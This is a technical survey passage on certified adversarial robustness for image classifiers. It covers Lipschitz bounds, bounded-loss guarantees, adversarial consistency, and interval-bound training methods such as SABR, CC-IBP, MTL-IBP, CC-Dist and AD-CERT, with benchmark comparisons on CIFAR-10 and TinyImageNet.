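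In 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson published LipNeXt, which extends Lipschitz networks to more than a billion parameters. It keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces learned convolutions with fixed shifts of the image. Transformers remain difficult to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

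The certificates still leave a lot of uncertainty at larger radii. For a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues certified 69.9% of test images at 36/255, and 76.1% withstood AutoAttack. At 108/255, the two figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere in that 22-point range.

### Errors in the Lipschitz constant

All of these certificates require a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the true one. Many methods estimate a layer's spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. The limits U_k can then be lower than the true maxima, which makes both the bounded loss and the certificate invalid, even if the loss is monotonic and translation-invariant. Gram iteration avoids this problem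 because it approaches the spectral norm from above.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in GloRo's published code while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proofs assume exact real numbers. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced numerical precision to speed up training.

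## What a small training loss guarantees about errors

If the limits U_k are valid, a low average bounded loss guarantees that few examples lack a certificate. Whenever an example has no certificate, at least one of its limits is zero or positive, so its bounded cross-entropy is

ln(1 + Σ e^(U_k)) ≥ ln(1 + e⁰) = ln 2 = 0.693.

The other examples add at least zero to the average. Therefore

share of examples without a certificate ≤ (average bounded loss)/ln 2.

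If the average training loss is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.693 = 29% of the examples lack a certificate. No allowed attack can succeed on the rest, which make up at least 71% of the examples.

### Certified examples with a high loss

A certificate does not guarantee a small loss. Suppose there are ten classes and all nine limits for an example are −0.01. The example has a certificate, but its bounded loss is ln(1 + 9e^(−0.01)) = 2.294, close to the ln 10 = 2.303 that a ten-way tie would give. If every example is like this, the formula gives an upper bound of 331% on the uncertified share, although the true share is zero.

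With K classes, an example is certified if its bounded loss is below ln 2 and is not certified if that loss is ln K or more. If the loss falls between these thresholds, the example may or may not be certified. This range is empty for two classes, but for 1,000 classes it extends from 0.693 to 6.908.

The scale of the scores is part of the problem, as in networks with a Lipschitz bound. Multiplying all the scores by 500 would lower the loss in the example to 0.059. A few examples with a very high loss can also dominate the average. If 1% of the examples have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 0.01, the average is 1.01 and the formula gives no useful limit, even though 99% of the examples have certificates. Counting certificates is therefore always more informative than dividing the loss by ln 2.

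### From training examples to new data

The guarantee so far covers only the examples in the average. The simplest way to get one for new data is to count certificates on a test set that was not used to train or choose the network. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the uncertified share among all images from the same source is at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the test set.

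Training examples can't be used this way, because training fitted the weights to them. Khim and Loh derived a bound that allows for this. It builds on their result that, for two classes and a monotonic loss, the worst-case loss of a classifier f equals the ordinary loss at its worst output, Ψf. For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1, this output is

Ψf(x, y) = θ·x + b − yε‖θ‖_q,

where θ is the list of weights and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm from the section on robust optimization. Existing theory about ordinary losses therefore applies to Ψf.

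With more than two classes, Khim and Loh require a loss that never falls when the score of an incorrect class rises and never rises when the score of the correct class rises. They don't need translation invariance, because they bound each score separately. They also handle the squared error in regression, which is not monotonic, by writing it as the maximum of two monotonic functions. This doubles one term of the bound.

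The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a set can match random labels on the training inputs. A set that matches random labels well can also fit the training data by chance. Suppose that ‖θ‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖θ‖_q ≤ M_q and every input has a Euclidean length of at most R. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its slope is never steeper than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average worst-case loss on new data exceeds the average on n training examples by at most

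2M₂R/√n + εM_q/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The attacker adds only the middle term. For K classes, Khim and Loh use the truncated hinge loss, which is 0 if the correct class's score leads by at least ρ and 1 if it doesn't lead. The factors of 2 and 1 in the first two terms become 8K/ρ and 4K/ρ.

This change matters a lot in, for example, a problem with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, R = 10, weights with M₂ = 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For an ℓ∞ ball, M_q limits the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most √784 = 28 here.

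| Term | Two classes | Ten classes, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity without an attacker | 0.082 | 3.27 |
| Attacker | 0.011 | 0.46 |
| Confidence | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.110 | 3.74 |

With two classes, the worst-case loss on new data is at most 0.11 higher than on the training data. With ten, the bound is too large to be informative, since the loss never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound's first term to 0.1 would take 64 million images. Khim and Loh acknowledge that the bound's linear growth with the number of classes, K, is not ideal.

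For neural networks, they let the attacker choose a different perturbation for every path from the first hidden layer to the output. The resulting scores equal IBP's limits, because each path uses the upper or lower limit of its first hidden unit, depending on the signs of the weights that follow. Their generalization bound therefore applies to networks with interval limits, but its complexity term grows with the product of the layers' norms. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* notes that such complexity bounds are typically vacuous for modern networks with very many parameters.

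### Consistency under attack

Even with unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest loss might not have the lowest error. Without an attacker, cross-entropy avoids this problem because it is classification-calibrated, or consistent, which means that driving the loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Mao and colleagues proved that if the set of classifiers is unrestricted, the error exceeds its minimum by at most √(2 × the excess cross-entropy).

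This guarantee does not hold when there is an attacker. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a counterexample in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapted from earlier work. Cat and dog images are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the attacker can move any image to any other point in the ball. The classifier outputs one number f(x) and predicts cat if it is positive and dog otherwise. If f is 0 everywhere, the classifier always predicts dog. Its error is 50% and its cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and no classifier can do better on either.

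Now let f be 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves every dog to the centre and every cat away from it, so the error under attack is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is only ln(1 + e^0.01) = 0.698, which is 0.005 above its minimum. Without an attacker, an excess loss of 0.005 would limit the excess error to 10 points, but here the excess error is 50 points. It remains 50 points as the two outputs shrink towards zero and the loss approaches its minimum.

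Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the only obstacle. They considered two-class losses φ(m) that are continuous, never rise with the margin m and approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is consistent under attack exactly when some number a satisfies

(φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 < φ(0).

When both classes are equally likely, a consistent loss must be lower on average for committing to one class than for a tie. No convex loss satisfies this, so cross-entropy and the hinge loss both fail. The non-convex loss 1 − p_y also fails, because its values at margins ρ and −ρ always average 0.5, which is also its value at a tie, φ(0). It passes if we first subtract a positive offset from the margin. The truncated hinge loss also passes, because its values at ρ and −ρ are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while its value at a tie is 1. All of these losses are monotonic and translation-invariant, so those two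 properties do not determine whether a loss is consistent.

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier et al., 2022) had already ruled out convex losses. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proved a related negative result for linear classifiers. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank et al., 2021) went further and proved that no continuous loss is consistent under attack without assumptions about the data. This last result doesn't contradict the positive result for the truncated hinge loss, because it concerns restricted sets of classifiers, such as linear models, while the positive result allows every possible classifier.

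These results matter less when robust classification is possible. If training brings the average worst-case cross-entropy close to zero, the ln 2 argument shows that the error under attack must also be close to zero. The counterexample requires data on which the loss can't fall below 0.693. It also has two equally good robust classifiers, "always cat" and "always dog". Frank's *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relates the failures of such losses to whether the best robust classifier is unique. Bao and colleagues found that convex losses can work under Massart's noise condition, which keeps the probability of each label away from 1/2.

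### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a loss that is easier to optimize than the truncated hinge but keeps some of its guarantees. With two classes, let m be the margin on the unaltered input and m′ the lowest margin in the perturbation set. If φ never rises with the margin and its slope is never steeper than ν, then

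worst-case loss = φ(m′) ≤ φ(m) + ν(m − m′).

The right-hand side is the smooth adversarial loss. It combines an ordinary loss with a penalty on how far an attacker can move the output. For several classes, Awasthi and colleagues derived versions from the Crammer-Singer, Weston-Watkins and Lee-Lin-Wahba losses. They used the second of these:

Σ φ(−d_k(x)) + ν × max over x′ of ‖d(x′) − d(x)‖₂.

This loss is translation-invariant, but it also penalizes changes that favour the correct class, so substituting upper bounds on the differences into it would not give an upper bound on the loss.

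The printed condition on ν is too weak when there are more than two classes. Suppose there are three classes, φ is the truncated hinge loss with ρ = 1, and ν = 1. If an attack reduces the correct class's lead over both rivals from 1 to 0, the worst-case loss is 2, but the smooth loss is only √2 ≈ 1.41. To guarantee an upper bound with K classes, ν must be at least √(K − 1) times the steepest slope of φ. A later version by Mao and colleagues includes this factor and replaces the first term with a loss from their cross-entropy family. The bound can be very loose. For the toy image (0.6, 0.4) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, cross-entropy plus the penalty with ν = √2 gives 3.40, compared with a true worst case of 0.680 and an interval bound of 1.104.

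The theoretical guarantee applies to a restricted set of classifiers H, such as networks with limited weights. The set must treat all classes alike. For every input, it must also contain a classifier that ranks the classes in the same order throughout the perturbation set, with all scores at least ρ apart. Then, for every classifier in H,

error under attack − lowest such error in H ≤ average smooth loss − lowest average truncated hinge loss in H + a correction.

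The truncated hinge loss here is the worst-case loss, summed over the incorrect classes. The correction compares what a single classifier in H can achieve on all inputs with what separate classifiers could achieve on each input. This correction is hard to compute in general.

If some classifier in H has a margin of at least ρ on every perturbed input, the correction and both minima are zero, and the error under attack is at most the average smooth loss. This is the elementary guarantee with 1 in place of ln 2. The theorem adds to this guarantee only when no classifier in H is perfectly robust, and in that case the minimum smooth loss may be well above the minimum truncated hinge loss.

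Awasthi and colleagues compared their method with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy based on how much an attack changes the output probabilities. Awasthi and colleagues constructed two binary classification problems in which minimizing the TRADES loss over linear classifiers does not minimize the error under attack, even though one of the problems has a perfectly robust linear classifier. The smooth loss succeeds on both problems with a suitable ρ.

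Both papers also trained large image classifiers with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the table, the first number in each network's name is its depth and the second its width factor. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | TRADES | Awasthi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | 86.07% / 55.66% | 84.50% / 55.79% |
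| CIFAR-10, 34-20 | 85.21% / 56.70% | 86.71% / 57.13% | 85.59% / 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 85.34% / 57.05% | 86.63% / 57.46% | 86.16% / 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | 62.25% / 30.63% | 63.10% / 31.05% |
| SVHN, 34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | 94.31% / 58.08% | 93.98% / 58.13% |

The first smooth loss improved clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points. It improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points under PGD, the attack that Awasthi and colleagues used to select the best version of each network. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the gain was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, so much of the apparent improvement in robustness disappeared.

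The theory does not fully cover these experiments. Both papers set ρ = ν = 1 on CIFAR-10, although ten classes require ν ≥ 3. Awasthi and colleagues also squared the norm in the penalty and estimated its maximum with PGD, which can miss the worst input. Neither paper reports certified accuracy.

### The lowest loss any classifier can reach

A high worst-case loss may come from the network or from the data. If the perturbation sets of a cat and a dog overlap, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses such overlaps to calculate the lowest possible error for two classes. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to cross-entropy, and *Lower Bounds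 on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends it to several classes and many other losses.

For cross-entropy, let q_i be the lowest probability that the classifier assigns to example i's correct class anywhere in that example's perturbation set. If examples from different classes have perturbation sets that share a point, their q_i sum to at most 1, because the class probabilities at that point sum to 1. The lowest possible average loss is the minimum of the average of −ln q_i under these constraints. This is a convex problem, and some classifier attains the minimum, though not necessarily a neural network.

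On some data, even perfect training can't make the elementary guarantee tight. Suppose one cat conflicts with two dogs. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog, which makes the loss (ln 3 + 2 ln 1.5)/3 = 0.637. This classifier's error under attack is one third, the lowest possible, but the elementary guarantee, which divides the loss by ln 2, only limits the error to 92%.

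With three classes, the lower bound on the loss can depend on whether three examples' sets all share a point, as well as on which pairs overlap. If the three examples conflict only in pairs, each can have a probability of 1/2 and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If all three sets share a point, the probabilities fall to 1/3 and the loss rises to ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Three ℓ∞ balls that overlap in pairs always share a point, but three ℓ2 balls may not. Leaving out constraints on groups larger than pairs makes the calculation faster and still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be looser.

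García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses that runs from 1 − p_y to cross-entropy and beyond. It overlaps with the family of Mao and colleagues, up to a change of parameter. From 1 − p_y to cross-entropy, each loss is at least as large as the one before it, so a lower bound for one is also valid for those above it. In a test on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, their solver failed to finish for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ radii, but an intermediate loss still gave a usable lower bound. In a synthetic test with three equally common classes, the lowest cross-entropy rose with the radius to ln 3, the loss of a classifier that gives every class the same probability.

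Because a bounded loss is never below the worst-case loss, these minima also limit what certified training can achieve on the same examples. Bhagoji and colleagues computed them for two-class problems from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that robustly trained networks came close to the minimum cross-entropy but did not reach it. The gap was wider at larger radii, and it was much larger for the error rate than for cross-entropy. The minimum is zero if no two examples from different classes have overlapping perturbation sets, which is more likely in a small sample than in the full population. A minimum of zero on the training set therefore does not show that a robust classifier exists for new images, or that a network of practical size could represent one.

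## Mixing bounds with attacks, 2021 to 2026

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training with a tighter relaxation often produced a worse network, although a tighter bound would be expected to help. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on MNIST. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to the same ordinarily trained network at many radii and taking the area under the certified-accuracy curve. They then trained a network with each relaxation and measured its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

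| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, backward limits throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with intervals, by far the loosest relaxation, produced the best network. hBox came second. It replaces the output of each unstable ReLU with an interval but treats all other units exactly.

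On any given network, a tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one certifies, so the highest certified accuracy achievable with the tighter relaxation is at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues proved that hBox is tighter than intervals, yet training with hBox gave a worse result. The training algorithm must therefore have failed to find better weights.

### Jumps in the bound

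Jovanović and colleagues blamed the relaxations' discontinuity and sensitivity. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to predict the effect of a small change in the weights. If the loss jumps, the slope on one side of the jump doesn't predict the loss on the other.

CROWN's bound can jump because it chooses between two lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, for each unstable ReLU with input a and output h. Suppose a = x + b, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and b is a trainable constant, and the network outputs −h. For b near zero, the true maximum of −h is 0. At b = −0.01, a ranges from −1.01 to 0.99, so CROWN uses h ≥ 0 and its upper bound on −h is exactly 0. At b = 0.01, the range extends further above zero than below it, so CROWN switches to h ≥ a and its upper bound jumps to 0.99, while interval bounds give 0 in both cases.

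The bound from hBox can jump when a ReLU changes from always active to unstable, because hBox then replaces an exact formula with an interval. Wong and Kolter's relaxation has no such jumps, since its slope q/(q − p) approaches 1 or 0 as a ReLU becomes stable. However, its loss can still depend on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, a problem called sensitivity, so a gradient is a good guide only for very small steps.

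Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove these faults, but improving one property often made another worse. Their explanation fits the results, but the relaxations differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one property.

Later work found some ways to benefit from tighter relaxations. De Palma cites a 2025 paper by Balauca and colleagues that makes training with tight relaxations possible by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise. Averaging over the noise turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Kaulen and colleagues also found a benefit when they retuned two much older methods, CROWN-IBP and IBP, on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for IBP. The best settings kept a substantial share of the tighter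 backward bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings ended almost entirely on interval bounds, and CROWN-IBP had no advantage in certified accuracy.

### Certifying after training

Most researchers instead stopped training on a true upper bound. A certificate depends only on the finished network, so the training loss need not provide one as long as it produces a network that a slower, stronger verifier can check afterwards.

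The usual verifier is branch and bound. It uses a relaxation to bound the score differences. If a bound is positive, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, with that ReLU either active or inactive. It then bounds each case and splits again where necessary. A case is finished once all its bounds are negative, and the search ends early if an attack finds a misclassified input.

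Intervals alone failed to certify the toy image (0.6, 0.4) at ε = 0.1, but it needs only one split, on the second ReLU. d_dog is at most −1 when that ReLU is inactive and at most −0.5 when it is active, so both cases are safe. Ship needs no split because its interval limit is already −1.

The number of cases can grow quickly, so the search often runs out of time on adversarially trained networks. Adding some interval loss to adversarial training makes the search easier. Pure interval training makes it even easier but lowers clean accuracy.

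### Small boxes

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, computes interval bounds over only a small part of the perturbation set. An attack first finds a point x_adv with a high loss. SABR then places a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the perturbation set, SABR moves its centre inwards just far enough to fit. Interval arithmetic over the box gives bounds on the score differences, which go into the cross-entropy as usual.

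At λ = 0, the box is the single point x_adv and SABR is adversarial training. At λ = 1, the box fills the perturbation set and SABR is interval training. The boxes are nested, so increasing λ never lowers the upper bounds or, because the loss is monotonic, the loss itself.

At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma used boxes with λ = 0.01, which let each colour value vary by only a hundredth of the full radius. At 8/255, the best λ was 0.7. Small boxes reduce the looseness that intervals accumulate from layer to layer, but the bounds cover only inputs inside the box, and the worst input may lie outside it.

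### From attack loss to bounded loss

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, suggested that SABR works well because one parameter moves it continuously between two extremes. They called a family of losses expressive if a parameter α from 0 to 1 has the following effects:

- at α = 0, the loss equals the attack loss L(z(x_adv), y);
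- at α = 1, it equals the bounded loss L(U, y);
- in between, it is continuous, never falls as α rises, and stays between the two.

To test whether the details of SABR mattered, they built simpler losses with the same property. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, mixes the two losses:

(1 − α) L(z(x_adv), y) + α L(U, y).

CC-IBP, named after convex combinations, mixes the score differences before computing the loss:

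L(v, y), where v_k = (1 − α) d_k(x_adv) + α U_k.

A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the two losses, so the combined loss is the attack loss to the power 1 − α times the bounded loss to the power α. All three versions compute the limits U_k with interval bound propagation.

### Why CC-IBP lies between the extremes

The proof needs both monotonicity and translation invariance. Since x_adv is in the perturbation set, its differences can't exceed the limits, so d_k(x_adv) ≤ U_k. A weighted average of two numbers lies between them, which gives

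d_k(x_adv) ≤ v_k ≤ U_k

for every incorrect class. The correct class's entry is 0 in all three lists. Monotonicity therefore gives

L(d(x_adv), y) ≤ L(v, y) ≤ L(U, y).

The right-hand side is the bounded loss. The left-hand side equals the attack loss, L(z(x_adv), y), because L is translation-invariant. Because L is monotonic and raising α never lowers any v_k, raising α never lowers the loss. If L is continuous, the CC-IBP loss also changes continuously with α.

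MTL-IBP averages the attack loss and the bounded loss, so its loss always lies between them. The argument still requires the attack loss to be no higher than the bounded loss. The 2018 theorem guarantees this for loss functions with the same two properties, monotonicity and translation invariance.

For a numerical case, suppose an attack on the toy image stops after one step, at (0.55, 0.45). The differences there are −1 for dog and −2 for ship, and the interval limits are 0.5 and −1. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses the midpoints, −0.25 and −1.5. Its loss is

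ln(1 + e^(−0.25) + e^(−1.5)) = ln(2.002) = 0.694.

MTL-IBP averages the attack loss of 0.408 and the bounded loss of 1.104 to get 0.756. The next table includes SABR, with λ in place of α.

| α or λ | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 0.1 | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.862 | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| 1 | 1.104 | 1.104 | 1.104 | 1.104 |

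The same numbers show what goes wrong without each property. The loss that sums (d_k + 1)² over the incorrect classes is not monotonic. It equals 1 at the attack's differences and 2.25 at the interval limits, but only 0.81 at the midpoints. The loss that sums max(0, z_k + 1) is not translation-invariant. It equals 2 at the attacked image but 0 when the differences replace the scores, so CC-IBP at α = 0 would not match the attack loss.

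### No guarantee below α = 1

The true worst-case loss of the toy image is 0.680. At α = 0.1, all four losses in the table are below this value, and Exp-IBP is still below it at α = 0.5. A mixed loss is certain to be an upper bound only at α = 1. At smaller α, whether it is one depends on how close the attack came to the worst input and how loose the limits are.

A low training loss therefore no longer guarantees anything about certificates, and the average loss divided by ln 2 is no longer an upper bound on the share of uncertified examples. Only the verifier's search after training can certify an example.

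Even the lower end of the range can fail in practice. In De Palma's experiments at 2/255, the training attack used a radius 2.1 times the certification radius. The attack may therefore find a point outside the perturbation set, where a score difference can exceed U_k. The proof then no longer applies, and the CC-IBP loss can be higher than the bounded loss. This doesn't affect the certificates, because the verifier uses the original radius.

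### Which mixture works best

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP can give very different losses for the same image. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's is −10 under attack, the interval upper bound on that difference is 5, and α = 0.1. CC-IBP mixes the two differences to get −8.5, so its loss is only 0.0002. MTL-IBP mixes the losses instead, giving the loss at the bound a weight of 0.1, so its loss is 0.50. When the correct class leads by a lot under attack, CC-IBP therefore does very little to reduce a loose bound, while MTL-IBP continues to reduce it. For convex losses like cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss at the same α.

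This difference matters less after tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance at about α = 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and about 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At these settings, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP had nearly the same accuracy, about 80% clean and 63% to 64% certified. At 8/255, all three losses worked best at about α = 0.5. Larger perturbations leave more cases for branch and bound to search, so training has to put more weight on the interval bounds.

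The largest gains were on TinyImageNet at 1/255. CC-IBP reached 38.61% clean and 26.39% certified accuracy, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for the best earlier method. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR just as carefully, it reached 38.68% and 25.85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from tuning rather than from the new formulas.

The rest of the training procedure can also matter more than the choice of formula. In 2021, Fan and Li used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 as a baseline in a layer-by-layer training scheme. At 8/255, interval bounds certified 26.22% of images for their network. De Palma and colleagues used the same loss and α and certified 34.61%, also with interval bounds. They attributed the gap partly to better initialization and regularization.

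Earlier work had assumed that a training loss should approximate the worst-case loss as closely as possible. De Palma and colleagues tested this for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the rest for validation. The exact worst-case loss would take too long to compute, so they approximated it by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference of 100 images and putting the resulting bounds into the loss. The best network was the one with the lowest sum of this loss and the ordinary loss.

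The closest approximation did not always give the best network. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses above the branch-and-bound loss, and therefore above the true worst case. At 8/255, they came from losses below the branch-and-bound loss, but this result is less clear because such losses could be above or below the true worst case. The experiment used only 100 images and five values of α per radius, so it can't locate the best α precisely.

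### CTBench

Published comparisons of these methods had used different code, network widths and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBench to remove these differences. They implemented the methods in one library and, for each benchmark, searched a grid of settings for the highest certified accuracy, with up to 250 evaluations.

Tuning narrowed many of the gaps between plain IBP and newer methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.28%, compared with 35.34% for SABR and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. The newer methods still had higher clean accuracy, at 52.71% for SABR and 54.28% for MTL-IBP, compared with 48.51% for IBP. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was well above IBP's, at 64.41% compared with 55.99%. TAPS and STAPS, which use intervals for the first part of a network and attacks for the rest, reached up to 64.21% there.

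### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

De Palma's February 2026 method, CC-Dist, uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher to improve clean accuracy. It adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the features of the certified network (the student) towards those of the teacher. The features are the inputs to the last affine layer, and both networks have the same architecture.

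If h_i(x′) is the student's feature i on a perturbed image and t_i is the teacher's on the original, the worst-case distance is

max over x′ of Σ (h_i(x′) − t_i)².

This function is not monotonic. Raising a feature reduces the distance while the feature is below the teacher's value and increases it once the feature is above that value, so substituting the features' upper bounds does not give a valid bound on the distance. Bounds on the score differences are not enough either, because the distance depends on the features themselves.

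As with the squared error on raw scores, each square is largest at one end of its interval, so De Palma's bound takes the worse end for every feature. If feature i lies between l_i and u_i, the bound is

Σ max((l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²).

This bound may be loose, because different features may need different images to reach their worse ends.

In the toy network, the intervals are 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 1.5 for h₂. Suppose the teacher's features are 1.8 and 0.2. Using only the upper limits gives a squared distance of 0.2² + 1.3² = 1.73, but the squared distance reaches 3.33 at the input (0.5, 0.5), where the student's features are 0 and 0.5. Taking the worse end of each interval gives 1.8² + 1.3² = 4.93, which is a valid upper bound.

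CC-Dist also shrinks the interval. It moves both ends towards the feature's value at x_adv, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss, and then takes the worse end. The result is the distance at the attacked image when α = 0 and the bound above when α = 1. In all the main experiments, the term's weight is 5 divided by the number of features.

De Palma trained six networks with each method and checked them with branch and bound, for at most ten minutes per image:

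| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Clean accuracy rose by one to three points on every benchmark. Certified accuracy rose by about half a point to a little over a point, except at 8/255, where the change was within the variation between runs. The teacher had to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. The student networks also took about 1.5 to 1.75 times as long to verify.

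### Soft labels on the attack side

In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Its loss is

(1 − α) KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α L(U, y).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For a fixed teacher, it equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as soft labels, minus a constant. Cross-entropy with soft labels is not monotonic, but this is harmless here because AD-CERT evaluates the KL term only at the attacked image and never applies it to bounds. The term that does use bounds has ordinary labels and is both monotonic and translation-invariant.

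Unlike MTL-IBP, AD-CERT is not an expressive loss, because at α = 0 it measures how closely the student matches the teacher and does not reduce to the attack loss. Its KL term also has a finite target for the gap between class scores, whereas ordinary cross-entropy always decreases as the correct class's lead grows. If the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.05, the KL term is lowest when the student's cat score exceeds its dog score by ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89.

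AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, slightly more than the 64.60% of De Palma's first CC-Dist network. A second comparison trained both methods with the same teacher, code and verifier:

| Dataset and radius | Clean, AD-CERT | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, AD-CERT | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 81.04% | 65.20% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% | 54.32% | 35.60% | 34.55% |
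| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% | 43.79% | 27.68% | 23.57% |

The 5.4-point gap at 2/255 overstates AD-CERT's advantage. CC-Dist was trained with settings chosen for AD-CERT and a teacher that De Palma had not selected for CC-Dist, and its certified accuracy was almost five points lower than in De Palma's own experiments. The paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap. With each method at its best published settings, the difference is about half a point, which could easily be due to chance when comparing single training runs.

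### Tuning and the test set

Kaulen and colleagues argued that a single pair of clean and certified accuracies per method is a poor basis for ranking methods. A researcher can usually trade one accuracy for the other by changing α, the training radius or the length of the warm-up, so a method may look better only because it was tuned for a different balance. They compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network from the same method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

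They searched for these networks automatically, running 100 trials from each of three random starts for every method and benchmark. During the search they estimated certified accuracy with fast verifiers, and afterwards they checked a selection of the best networks with branch and bound for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The next table compares CTBench's results with a network from each front. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

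| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned | TinyImageNet, CTBench | TinyImageNet, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
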